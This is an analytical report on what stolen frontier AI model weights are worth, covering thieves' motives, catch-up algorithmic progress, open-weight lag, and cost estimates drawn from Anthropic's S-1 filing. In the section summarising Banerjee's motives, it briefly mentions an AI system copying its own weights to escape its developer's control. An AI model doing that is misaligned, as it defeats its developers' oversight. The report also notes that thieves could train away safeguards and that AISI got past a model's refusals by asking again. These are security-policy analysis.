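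It also depends on where developers use the extra inference. Ord discusses a second possibility, in which they use it during training. A model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to reach the same answers directly. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which repeated this cycle many times. Its final network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without searching through possible moves, roughly the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185. A thief who took the network would have got the professional-level player without paying for the computing used in its practice games, but would have had to pay for search to get the stronger one. If language models develop in the same way, more of the spending on inference will go into producing the weights, and stealing them will save more.

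The scenario of fixed training and rising inference fits many of the models that followed GPT-4, but not Grok 4. Ord later argued, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that pre-training growth had stalled. He has also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so its gains bring a lasting rise in inference costs. In response to this second argument, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argued that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. A thief would benefit from cheaper chips and better serving software, but not from newer models that do the same work with fewer tokens.

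Ord's revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), claims only that greater use of inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. It makes an exception for a thief who wants good performance on a few tasks, such as acquiring information about chemical or biological weapons, and so avoids the cost of running a public service. The blog post *Scaling inference* points out that if developers get more performance from inference, their models could be smaller than they otherwise would be, and smaller files are easier to steal.

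### Dave Banerjee's reasons for stealing weights

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* is a short list of what various thieves might do with the weights. Banerjee says he wrote it hastily, and two of its entries are reasons not to steal weights, as one reader complained.

Banerjee thinks a thief wouldn't profit from selling public access to the model. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. Even if the stolen model were unreleased, he expects the developer to release its best model and undercut the thief. Selling access can be profitable. Pandaily's report put DeepSeek's theoretical daily profit at 545% of its computing cost if it had charged R1's price for every token. But a thief would have to compete with companies that buy computing on a much larger scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in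 2026. A public service would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on suspicious services.

Banerjee also says that weights reveal the architecture but few of the developer's research methods, except when the model was trained on internal documents and a thief could question it. The reader doubted that current models know how their developers trained them, but thought the weights might reveal more about the architecture and training data than Banerjee allowed. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too. A rival with both could also avoid some of the experiments.

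He considers resale possible but doubtful. Another state might pay $100 million or more, but it would face the same obstacles to profiting from a public service or learning the developer's methods. It might also be able to wait a few months and download an open-weight model almost as good. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

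Banerjee also lists motives other than selling the model, and their benefits don't depend on what the developer spent on training. A thief could train away the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development. An activist could publish it, though he thinks this very unlikely. An AI system could copy its own weights to escape its developer's control. The most obvious benefit to a state is access to an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical example, the model makes research five times as fast, so a year's work would take about ten weeks.

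### A rival developer and the price of a delay

A rival that was about to train an equivalent model saves the most money, but less than the developer spent. If a company in OpenAI's position in 2024 had stolen equivalents of every model it planned to release, it would have saved the roughly $500 million that the final runs cost. It would still have needed most of the $4.5 billion of research compute to build its later models. A newcomer that wanted only one model could save much more of the research cost, if it would otherwise have paid for that research.

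The rival also saves time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's new methods would need a new training run, which might take three months. Preparing the run and testing the result add more time.

Suppose a rival would need seven months to build a model: three to prepare, three for a $100 million training run, and one for post-training and tests. If it steals the model instead, it needs one month to get it working, so it gains six months. With the model, it earns an extra $30 million a month after paying for the chips that serve customers.

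| Assumption | Training cost avoided | Profit from the time gained | Value of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit stays at $30 million a month | $100 million | $180 million | $280 million |
| Profit falls 15% a month as competitors improve | $100 million | $125 million | $225 million |
| Profit falls 15% a month, and the rival trains its own model anyway | $0 | $125 million | $125 million |
| A free equivalent appears after four months, and the rival would have waited for it | $0 | $90 million | $90 million |

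If the rival earns a steady profit of more than about $17 million a month from the model, six months of that profit are worth more than the $100 million training run. In the third row, the rival still wants the experience of training a model, or fears that customers will recognise the stolen one if it is never replaced. In the last row, the stolen model starts earning after one month and loses its advantage three months later, because open-weight models lag by four months. The rival avoids no training cost in that case because it would not have trained a model itself.

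Profit figures must include the cost of the chips used to serve customers. If the theft frees the rival's training cluster for that work, an estimate that counts the saved chip time in full and also treats those chips as free when calculating profit counts the saving twice.

### A state that is short of chips

A market price of $2 per chip-hour understates what a training run costs a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips, because the state must give up other work that the chips could have done. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can still train competitive models because it can give a few priority projects enough computing. China's limited total supply of chips restricts how many models it can train at once and how widely it can deploy them.

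In the earlier example, running 10,000 chips for 90 days costs $43 million at market prices. If the state's next-best project for those chips would have been worth $6 per chip-hour, avoiding the run is worth about $130 million to it. Nobody publishes this hourly value, and officials may not know it themselves, but it can't be much below the market price for a government that would gladly buy more chips at the market price.

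More money doesn't quickly solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more costly for China to produce chips in the numbers it needs, and that its leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that it takes 4.5 to 5.1 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950-series chips to match one Nvidia Blackwell chip. If the 10,000 chips in the example were Blackwells, the same run would need 45,000 to 51,000 of Huawei's. With only 10,000 Huawei chips, it would take 13 to 15 months instead of three, even if the cluster worked perfectly.

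Theft saves that time, but the state then needs chips to run the model. vLLM recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. If the 10,000 chips were B300s, they could run 1,250 copies of a model that size. The user's test used 16 older H200s for one copy, so 10,000 H200s could run 625 copies. Either number could be very useful to an intelligence agency or a research laboratory, but both are too small for a national service for hundreds of millions of people. The theft therefore helps most where a small number of copies can do valuable work.

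Instead of stealing weights or training a model unaided, a Chinese developer can also use distillation, which means sending questions to an American model and training its own model on the answers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that distillation needs no access to weights and saves the developer some computing, because the American company's chips produce the training data (CNAS, 2026). If distillation would have produced a model nearly as good as the stolen one, theft saves only the training that distillation still requires and the time that training takes.

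It is hard to put a dollar value on what that time is worth to a government. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous" to the United States. If so, a theft that removed six months of that lead would matter a great deal to both governments, whatever the training run cost.

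### A criminal group

A fraud gang avoids no training cost by stealing a frontier model, because it would otherwise have rented access to a commercial model or downloaded an open one. It can afford to run a large model privately. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, lists eight B300s at $53.92 an hour on a plan without guaranteed availability, or about $39,000 for a month of continuous use. The gang would pay the same rate to run stolen weights as to run Kimi K3, which is free to download.

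The gang may save money if the stolen model needs less computing than an open-weight model to do the same work. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek's V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They suggest that criminals may turn to open-weight models for this reason, instead of trying to get around a closed model's safeguards. If the gang's work requires the same ratio of tokens, and both models cost the same per token, stealing the stronger one would save between $20,000 and $59,000 a month in chip rental.

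## What would a later developer pay for an equivalent model?

A rival developer can train a model of a given ability more cheaply each year, and a fraud gang can download one for free once somebody publishes it. The replacement cost of stolen weights therefore falls, however much the original developer spent.

### Why an equivalent gets cheaper faster than a copy

Repeating an old training run takes a fixed amount of computation, so its cost can fall only as chips improve. Epoch AI puts that improvement at 49% more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $67 million a year later, if rental prices for computation fall accordingly.

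A developer who only needs an equally capable model can also cut the amount of arithmetic. Researchers call this algorithmic or software progress, and measure it by how much the training computing needed for a given level of capability falls in a year. The two effects multiply:

cost of an equivalent after *t* years = original cost ÷ (software rate × hardware rate)^*t*

If software progress cuts the cost of training an equivalent model by a factor of 3 each year and hardware progress cuts it by a factor of 1.49, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Ord used a combined factor of about 4, from Epoch AI's 2024 work.

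Much of the software progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek's V3, released almost six years later. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, V3's training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. The article attributes a large part of the gain to careful filtering and to text written by other models. Good data can be expensive, and the article puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. If a later developer uses a tenth of the computing but pays more for data, its total cost falls by less than a factor of ten.

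The later developer also knows more about what works, so it spends less on experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. The first developer has to pay for that work, but once the method is public, others can use it without repeating the research.

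### Measuring the rate

For several years the standard estimate was that the compute needed to train an equivalent model fell by a factor of 3 each year. That estimate came from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others. The paper covered only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning models and most of the post-training that came later.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried again with newer models. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They then assumed that:

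capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with extra computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so differences in their capability should come from differences in training compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

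The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. Each family has only four models. The first two families gave rates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

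The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of twelve scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less computing than any before them. The slope shows how fast the computing needed for that score fell. The median slope was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgment of which lines were most reliable was 57-fold, which the article rounds to 60.

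The individual slopes ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, and some lines had only two models on them. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and because reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for developers who are catching up.

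*The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that, once post-training is included, the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The published estimates it collects run from 1.1 to 300. A simpler comparison in the paper gives a factor of only 2 to 5. It uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about as much training computing as GPT-3 but did much better on a standard test of knowledge.

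### Why followers improve faster than leaders

Some estimates measure how quickly the best developers' methods improve. Others measure how quickly anyone can reach an old level of capability with less computing, which *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls catch-up. Replacement cost depends on catch-up, since it doesn't matter to a buyer who found the cheaper method.

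The first developer to reach a new level of capability often uses far more computing than necessary. Grok 3 set one of the records in MIRI's data. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the computing. In a measure of catch-up, that difference counts as progress, even though it came from Anthropic already having a better training method and not from training becoming ten times more efficient in a week.

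Followers also learn from the leader's model, since they know the result is possible and can train on text the model has written. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model while using about 3% of the computing. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their main estimate to measure the effect of computing in the final run. MIRI kept them in, which is the right choice for replacement cost as long as the follower can get the data.

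Part of the difference is probably an artefact of MIRI's method, which picks the model that used the least computing at each level, so one estimate that is much too low can set the whole trend. Early versions of the analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year, before the author corrected a few errors in Epoch AI's database.

A matching score may not mean an equivalent model either. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, one of the key points on the line that starts with Llama 3.1 405B, has 1.2 billion weights and outscored GPT-4 on the index, but probably few GPT-4 users would have accepted it as a replacement. In another comparison, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the computing to train as a larger Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, and beat it. But the newer model cost more to run on the tests because it wrote much longer answers, so a heavy user would lose part of the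 saving.

### A $100 million model one year later

The table applies these rates to a final run that cost $100 million. The last column also assumes that the amount of computing a dollar buys rises by 49% over the year.

| Basis | Fall in computing needed | Cost at the old price of computing | Cost at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original run | None | $100 million | $67 million |
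| The 2024 estimate, pre-training only | 3 times | $33 million | $22 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | $17 million | $11 million |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | $10 million | $7 million |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | $6 million | $4 million |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | $1.7 million | $1.1 million |

The ranges are wider than the differences between the rows. At the old price, Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 gives $100 million down to $2 million, and the MIRI author's personal range of 2 to 200 gives $50 million down to $500,000.

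For a competent developer who can learn from existing models and mostly wants the same benchmark results, a reduction of roughly 10 to 16 times seems reasonable, so an equivalent model would cost $6 million to $10 million before any change in chip prices. A developer who needs a model that is as good across the board, or who can't train on other models' outputs, would probably pay closer to $17 million or $33 million. The lowest figure, $1.7 million, is hard to defend as a central estimate because it relies on an average that a few extreme slopes pull upwards.

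These rates suggest that the hypothetical rival would have needed less than $20 million to match a two-year-old, $100 million model. Repeating the original training run would have cost $70 million by then, but threefold annual software progress would have cut the cost of an equivalent model to about $8 million.

GPT-4 allows a test over a longer period. It was the first model in MIRI's data to score above 20 on the index, and the computing needed to reach that score then fell by a factor of 8.6 a year until July 2025, or about 150 over the 28 months. Dividing GPT-4's training cost of $78 million, at cloud prices, by 150 gives roughly $500,000. That figure is for a model that matches GPT-4's average score, which, as EXAONE shows, may guarantee little. Even if a true equivalent cost ten times as much, $5 million would be a small part of the $78 million that writers on model theft still cite.

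### What followers have spent

Denain and Wu argued that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the frontier could get the same results "for a fraction of the original cost". The final training runs of several Chinese models support this. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek's V3, which had a stated cost of $5.6 million, used about a tenth of the computing of Llama 3, the next best open model. Meta had released the largest Llama 3 model five months earlier.

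Data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow similar comparisons with closed models. The scores are from its Capabilities Index.

| Later model | Earlier model | Time between releases | Scores, later and earlier | Later model's computing as a share of the earlier one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 months | 142.2 and 142.0 | 12% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | Nearly 6 months | 148.2 and 150.0 | 9% |
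| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | Grok 4 | 16 days | 145.8 and 147.4 | 1% |

Epoch AI labels its computing figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so the last two shares could be wrong by a large factor. The third row also shows why turning such comparisons into yearly rates would be a mistake. Alibaba can't have learned much from Grok 4 in 16 days. Alibaba's final run was probably cheaper because it had a more efficient recipe, perhaps helped by the outputs of other models, and because xAI had used an unusually large amount of computing.

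Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $9 million at the rate DeepSeek reported for V3's pre-training, or $15 million at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions. These figures cover only the final run. If Moonshot used 4 to 8 times as much compute for research as for its final runs, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, Kimi K2.5's share of that research compute would cost roughly $40 million to $120 million.

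Followers still pay for experiments, but on a much smaller scale. A year of research compute cost MiniMax about 3%, and Z.ai about 4%, of what OpenAI spent in 2024. These percentages roughly indicate the cost of staying several months behind, not the price of an equivalent model, because neither company matched OpenAI's best models of the time and each company's spending covers several models. An established follower could add one more model for much less than its yearly total, but a newcomer would first have to pay for much of the team and the experiments.

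Training on a rival model's answers can reduce the cost further. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. At an assumed price of one to ten cents per exchange, the answers would have cost between $130,000 and $1.3 million. MiniMax would also have had to pay for training, but even $1.3 million is small compared with the cost of working out how to build a model that gives such answers.

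### When an equal model is free to download

Once a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the replacement cost is only the cost of adapting that model to the buyer's purpose. Turning its V3 base into R1 cost DeepSeek $294,000, which gives an idea of the cost of an ambitious adaptation when the developer already knows how to do it. Many buyers would need much less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, and got around this by asking again. When that doesn't work, someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away.

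Open-weight models have lagged by four months since January 2026, which corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The two estimates are too close to show whether the gap is growing.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a buyer who wanted an equally good model had to train one or pay OpenAI for access. In April 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index to GPT-5's 150.0. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, but for general use, the replacement cost of GPT-5's weights had fallen to roughly the cost of a download and some engineering in a little over eight months. The average lag is shorter because GPT-5 was no longer the best closed model by then.

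The free model may need expensive hardware, though usually not for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Open models can also be cheap to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Claude cost $15.17 per task at Anthropic's advertised prices, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at Z.ai's. A thief running stolen Claude weights wouldn't pay Anthropic's profit margin, so the difference for them would be smaller.

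A general score can hide a longer delay in the skill a buyer cares about. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. AISI's tests in July had shown a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter lag came from tasks that each require a particular skill, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

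*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that an early version of Epoch AI's cyber index combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). An attacker also has to find the flaw, and a model that matches an older closed one on the index might be worse at that.

The lag could also be longer after a sudden advance. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed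 American models. GLM-5.2 can't replace those models for someone who needs what only they can do, so the replacement cost is still the cost of training a new model.

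## What does the method give for a frontier developer in 2026?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October 2026, contains the most detailed accounts of a frontier developer. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending earlier, but their models were behind the best American ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic would be the first stand-alone frontier developer to list on the stock market. An outsider can now estimate what one model cost from such a company's total spending, instead of from a guess at how many chips the training run used.

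Under mid-range assumptions, a flagship Claude model from mid-2026 cost about $3.5 billion to develop, and a competent rival could build its equal a year later for about $190 million. Under other defensible assumptions, the rival's cost could be anywhere from $24 million to $2.6 billion.

### Anthropic's revenue and computing bill

The revenue, computing and operating-loss figures in the table are from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). The other rows are from Tom's Hardware.

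| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (press estimate) | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (press estimate) | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
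| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

The $5.93 billion is what remains of the computing bill after subtracting the cost of serving customers and the highest plausible cost of free access. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, so uncertainty about that cost could raise the figure by only about 11%.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that this is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, or growth of about fourfold each year. Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation programme.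 It had made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter.

Customers now pay for most of the research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve Claude, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a SemiAnalysis calculation that Anthropic had used up only $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June. The $9.4 billion doesn't measure what its models cost, because it leaves out everything that revenue paid for.

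The first-half net loss of $80.7 billion is no better as a measure of development cost. As in 2025, most of it ($72.4 billion) was a change in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

### Research as an expense

Anthropic recognises its spending on computing "as compute becomes available to us", according to its filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware. It counts that spending under one of three main costs: serving customers, research and development, or sales and marketing. Training a model therefore reduces Anthropic's profit in the period when it uses the chips, even if the model earns money for another year.

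American accounting rules generally treat research as an expense. A company can't also carry that money on its balance sheet as an asset, so the book value of Claude's weights should be zero or close to it. The rules let companies treat some software development as an asset, but that is unlikely to include much of a training run. OpenAI's 2024 figures for investors spread part of its research compute over several years, so its yearly research costs aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

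The share price doesn't give a value for the weights either, because buyers get a part of the whole company, including its customers, staff and computing contracts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set a range of $70 to $78 a share, and Anthropic (2026) announced a final price of $83 on 18 November.

Research spending other than computing is harder to find. Revenue plus the operating loss gives total costs of $16.98 billion for the first half. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, and sales, marketing and partner fees cost $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times. That leaves $11.4 billion for research and development and all remaining costs. Subtracting computing leaves between $4.8 billion and $5.5 billion, depending on where Anthropic records the computing for free users.

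This remainder is a loose upper limit on what Anthropic spent on staff and data together. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating result, which excludes stock pay and some other items. For the first nine months of 2026, the adjusted profit was $4.08 billion, according to CNN Chile, and about $2.5 billion of that came in the third quarter. The first half's adjusted profit was therefore about $1.6 billion, compared with an actual loss of $0.69 billion, so the excluded items came to about $2.3 billion. Without those items, the remainder is $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion, which covers salaries, data, rent and legal fees.

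### What the accounts leave out

The published figures don't include the cost of any single model because Anthropic runs its computing as one pool. It released two models in September, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and an experiment in August might have contributed to both or neither.

An outsider also cannot tell how many training runs Anthropic abandoned, because failed and successful runs look the same in a computing bill.

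A third gap is internal use, which the accounts don't separate from training. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and it isn't always clear which internal use should count as research. When Claude writes the code for a training experiment, the computing replaces an engineer's time and arguably belongs in the cost of the model, but the computing used to draft a sales contract doesn't belong there.

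The pool may also include some idle time. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its computing base didn't change with customer demand within each period. Chips that customers don't need are available for research, whether or not researchers have as good a use for them.

### One flagship model, step by step

Suppose Anthropic released one flagship model at the end of December 2025 and the next at the end of June 2026. The releases are hypothetical, but the example uses Anthropic's actual spending for the first half of 2026.

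The calculation has three steps:

full development cost = assigned share of (research compute + research staff + data)

cost of what the weights carry = final run + *c* × (full development cost − final run)

cost of an equivalent after one year = cost of what the weights carry ÷ *f*

Here *c* is the share of the other spending that this model needed, and *f* is the factor by which the cost of an equivalent model falls in a year.

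| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, as a share of the $5.93 billion | 20% | 10% | none |
| Final runs, as a share of research compute | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Flagship's share of the computing for all final runs | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Rule for assigning research, staff and data | In proportion to final runs | In proportion to final runs | All to the flagship |
| Research staff, six months | $0.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
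| Data, six months | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Share of the other spending that this model needed (*c*) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One year's fall in cost (*f*) | 16 times | 10 times | 3 times |

The share for internal use is a guess. At 10%, internal use would have cost about $590 million, a quarter of what Anthropic spent on serving all its paying customers. At 20%, it would have cost half as much as serving them, which is hard to believe unless it includes a great deal of automated research.

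The share for final runs is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and its range reflects uncertainty about the cost of GPT-4.5. The estimate is two years old and describes a different company. The flagship's share of the final runs is also a guess, since Anthropic releases several sizes of model and doesn't disclose what any of them cost to train.

Anthropic had about 3,200 employees in the middle of the first half, based on working back from 5,300 in September at the yearly growth rate that Financial Express reports. The estimate of staff costs assumes that two-thirds of them worked on research, at a yearly cost of $400,000 each in the low case, $1 million in the middle case and $2.4 million in the high case. The low figure is pay without shares, and the high figure adds the roughly $2 million a year per employee that Anthropic's unrecorded share awards imply.

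Epoch AI has put OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data in the billions of dollars, but some of this is for computing and staff that the estimate already counts. A data cost above the high case of $1.5 billion is unlikely, because $1.5 billion would already take up around half of the $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion that had to cover salaries and everything else.

The cost of the final training run counts in full, but the weights contain only part of what Anthropic learned during the six months. There is no published estimate of how large that part is, so *c* is a judgment.

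The last step uses published estimates of how fast the computing needed for an equivalent model falls. The middle case is Epoch AI's best guess, the low case is the median in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article, and the high case is the older estimate that covered only pre-training. The calculation holds the price of computing constant, even though chips improve each year, because a rival couldn't count on cheaper rental given what Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter.

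The table below gives the results under these assumptions. The third column repeats the middle case but includes in the flagship's cost all spending on research, staff and data since the previous flagship.

| | Low | Middle, in proportion to final runs | Middle, everything since the last flagship | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $70 million | $270 million | $270 million | $760 million |
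| Research compute, including the final run | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Research staff | $0.1 billion | $0.55 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Data | $0.05 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Full development cost | $1.3 billion | $3.5 billion | $6.9 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Cost of what the weights carry | $390 million | $1.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $7.7 billion |
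| Cost of an equivalent one year later | $24 million | $190 million | $360 million | $2.6 billion |

Security writers usually cite a figure like those in the first row. Its middle figure of $270 million is plausible compared with the $490 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, because Anthropic divides its computing among several models. It is about a thirteenth of the full development cost and a seventh of the cost of producing what the weights contain.

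A year later, the final-run figure of $270 million is too high instead of too low. The cost of an equivalent model starts at $1.9 billion and falls tenfold over the year, so it drops below $270 million after about ten months. Around that date, the final-run figure would be about right, but only because two large errors cancel. It leaves out most of the development cost, and it doesn't account for the model's age.

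The low case uses the least expensive value for every assumption and the high case uses the most expensive, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle than near either end. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 provides an outside check. It nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, and its share of Moonshot's research compute may have cost $40 million to $120 million. It seems reasonable that matching a larger 2026 model would cost somewhat more.

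### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives these costs for an equivalent model after one year:

| Assumption changed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fall in cost: 16 or 3 times | $120 million | $620 million |
| Flagship's share of final runs: 25% or 75% | $90 million | $280 million |
| Share of other spending that the model needed: 25% or 75% | $110 million | $270 million |
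| Rule for assigning costs: in proportion, or everything to the flagship | $190 million | $360 million |
| Research staff: $0.4 billion or $2.6 billion | $170 million | $220 million |
| Internal use: 20% or none | $170 million | $200 million |
| Data: $0.2 billion or $1.5 billion | $180 million | $210 million |
| Final runs' share of research compute: 6% or 17% | $180 million | $200 million |

The yearly fall in cost has the largest effect on the estimate, and the table understates that effect. Epoch AI's 80% range for the rate is a 2- to 50-fold fall per year, which would give estimates from $930 million down to $37 million. Better accounts wouldn't narrow this range, because the rate depends on how fast other developers improve their methods.

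The cost of the final training run has the smallest effect on the estimate. Outsiders have put a lot of effort into working out chip-hours and rental prices for single runs, but once the developer's total spending is known, an error of nearly a factor of two in the final run's cost changes the estimate by only a few percent. The estimate depends more on how much of the other 90% of research compute is counted toward the model.

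At release, before any fall in cost, the result depends mostly on that division. The cost of what the weights contain is $0.9 billion if the flagship accounted for a quarter of the final runs, and $3.6 billion if all costs since the previous flagship are assigned to it. Anthropic's managers could narrow this range with their records of which jobs ran on which chips, but they would still have to decide how to divide the cost of an experiment that helped several models.

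The estimate also assumes that staff and data become cheaper as fast as computing does. If staff and data costs didn't fall at all, an equivalent model would cost about $550 million after a year instead of $190 million. That figure is probably too high, because a follower can manage with a much smaller payroll than Anthropic's. MiniMax paid $48 million for its entire staff in the first nine months of 2025. But a rival that has to hire experienced researchers in California would save less on staff than on computing.

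The result also depends on which months of spending are counted. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold in a year, so research done a quarter earlier would have cost about a third less. If the June flagship depended mainly on that earlier work, the middle result falls from $190 million to about $140 million. It rises to about $360 million for a later flagship developed over six months at the third quarter's rate of spending, assuming research took the same share of computing as in the first half.

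That share may have been lower in the third quarter, because Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved. The higher price of that capacity also complicates an appraisal, because it may not be an unusual cost that another builder could avoid. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing in the near term. A rival that needed thousands of chips at short notice would probably have to pay the same price.

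## Is the cost of training a floor under the value of stolen weights?

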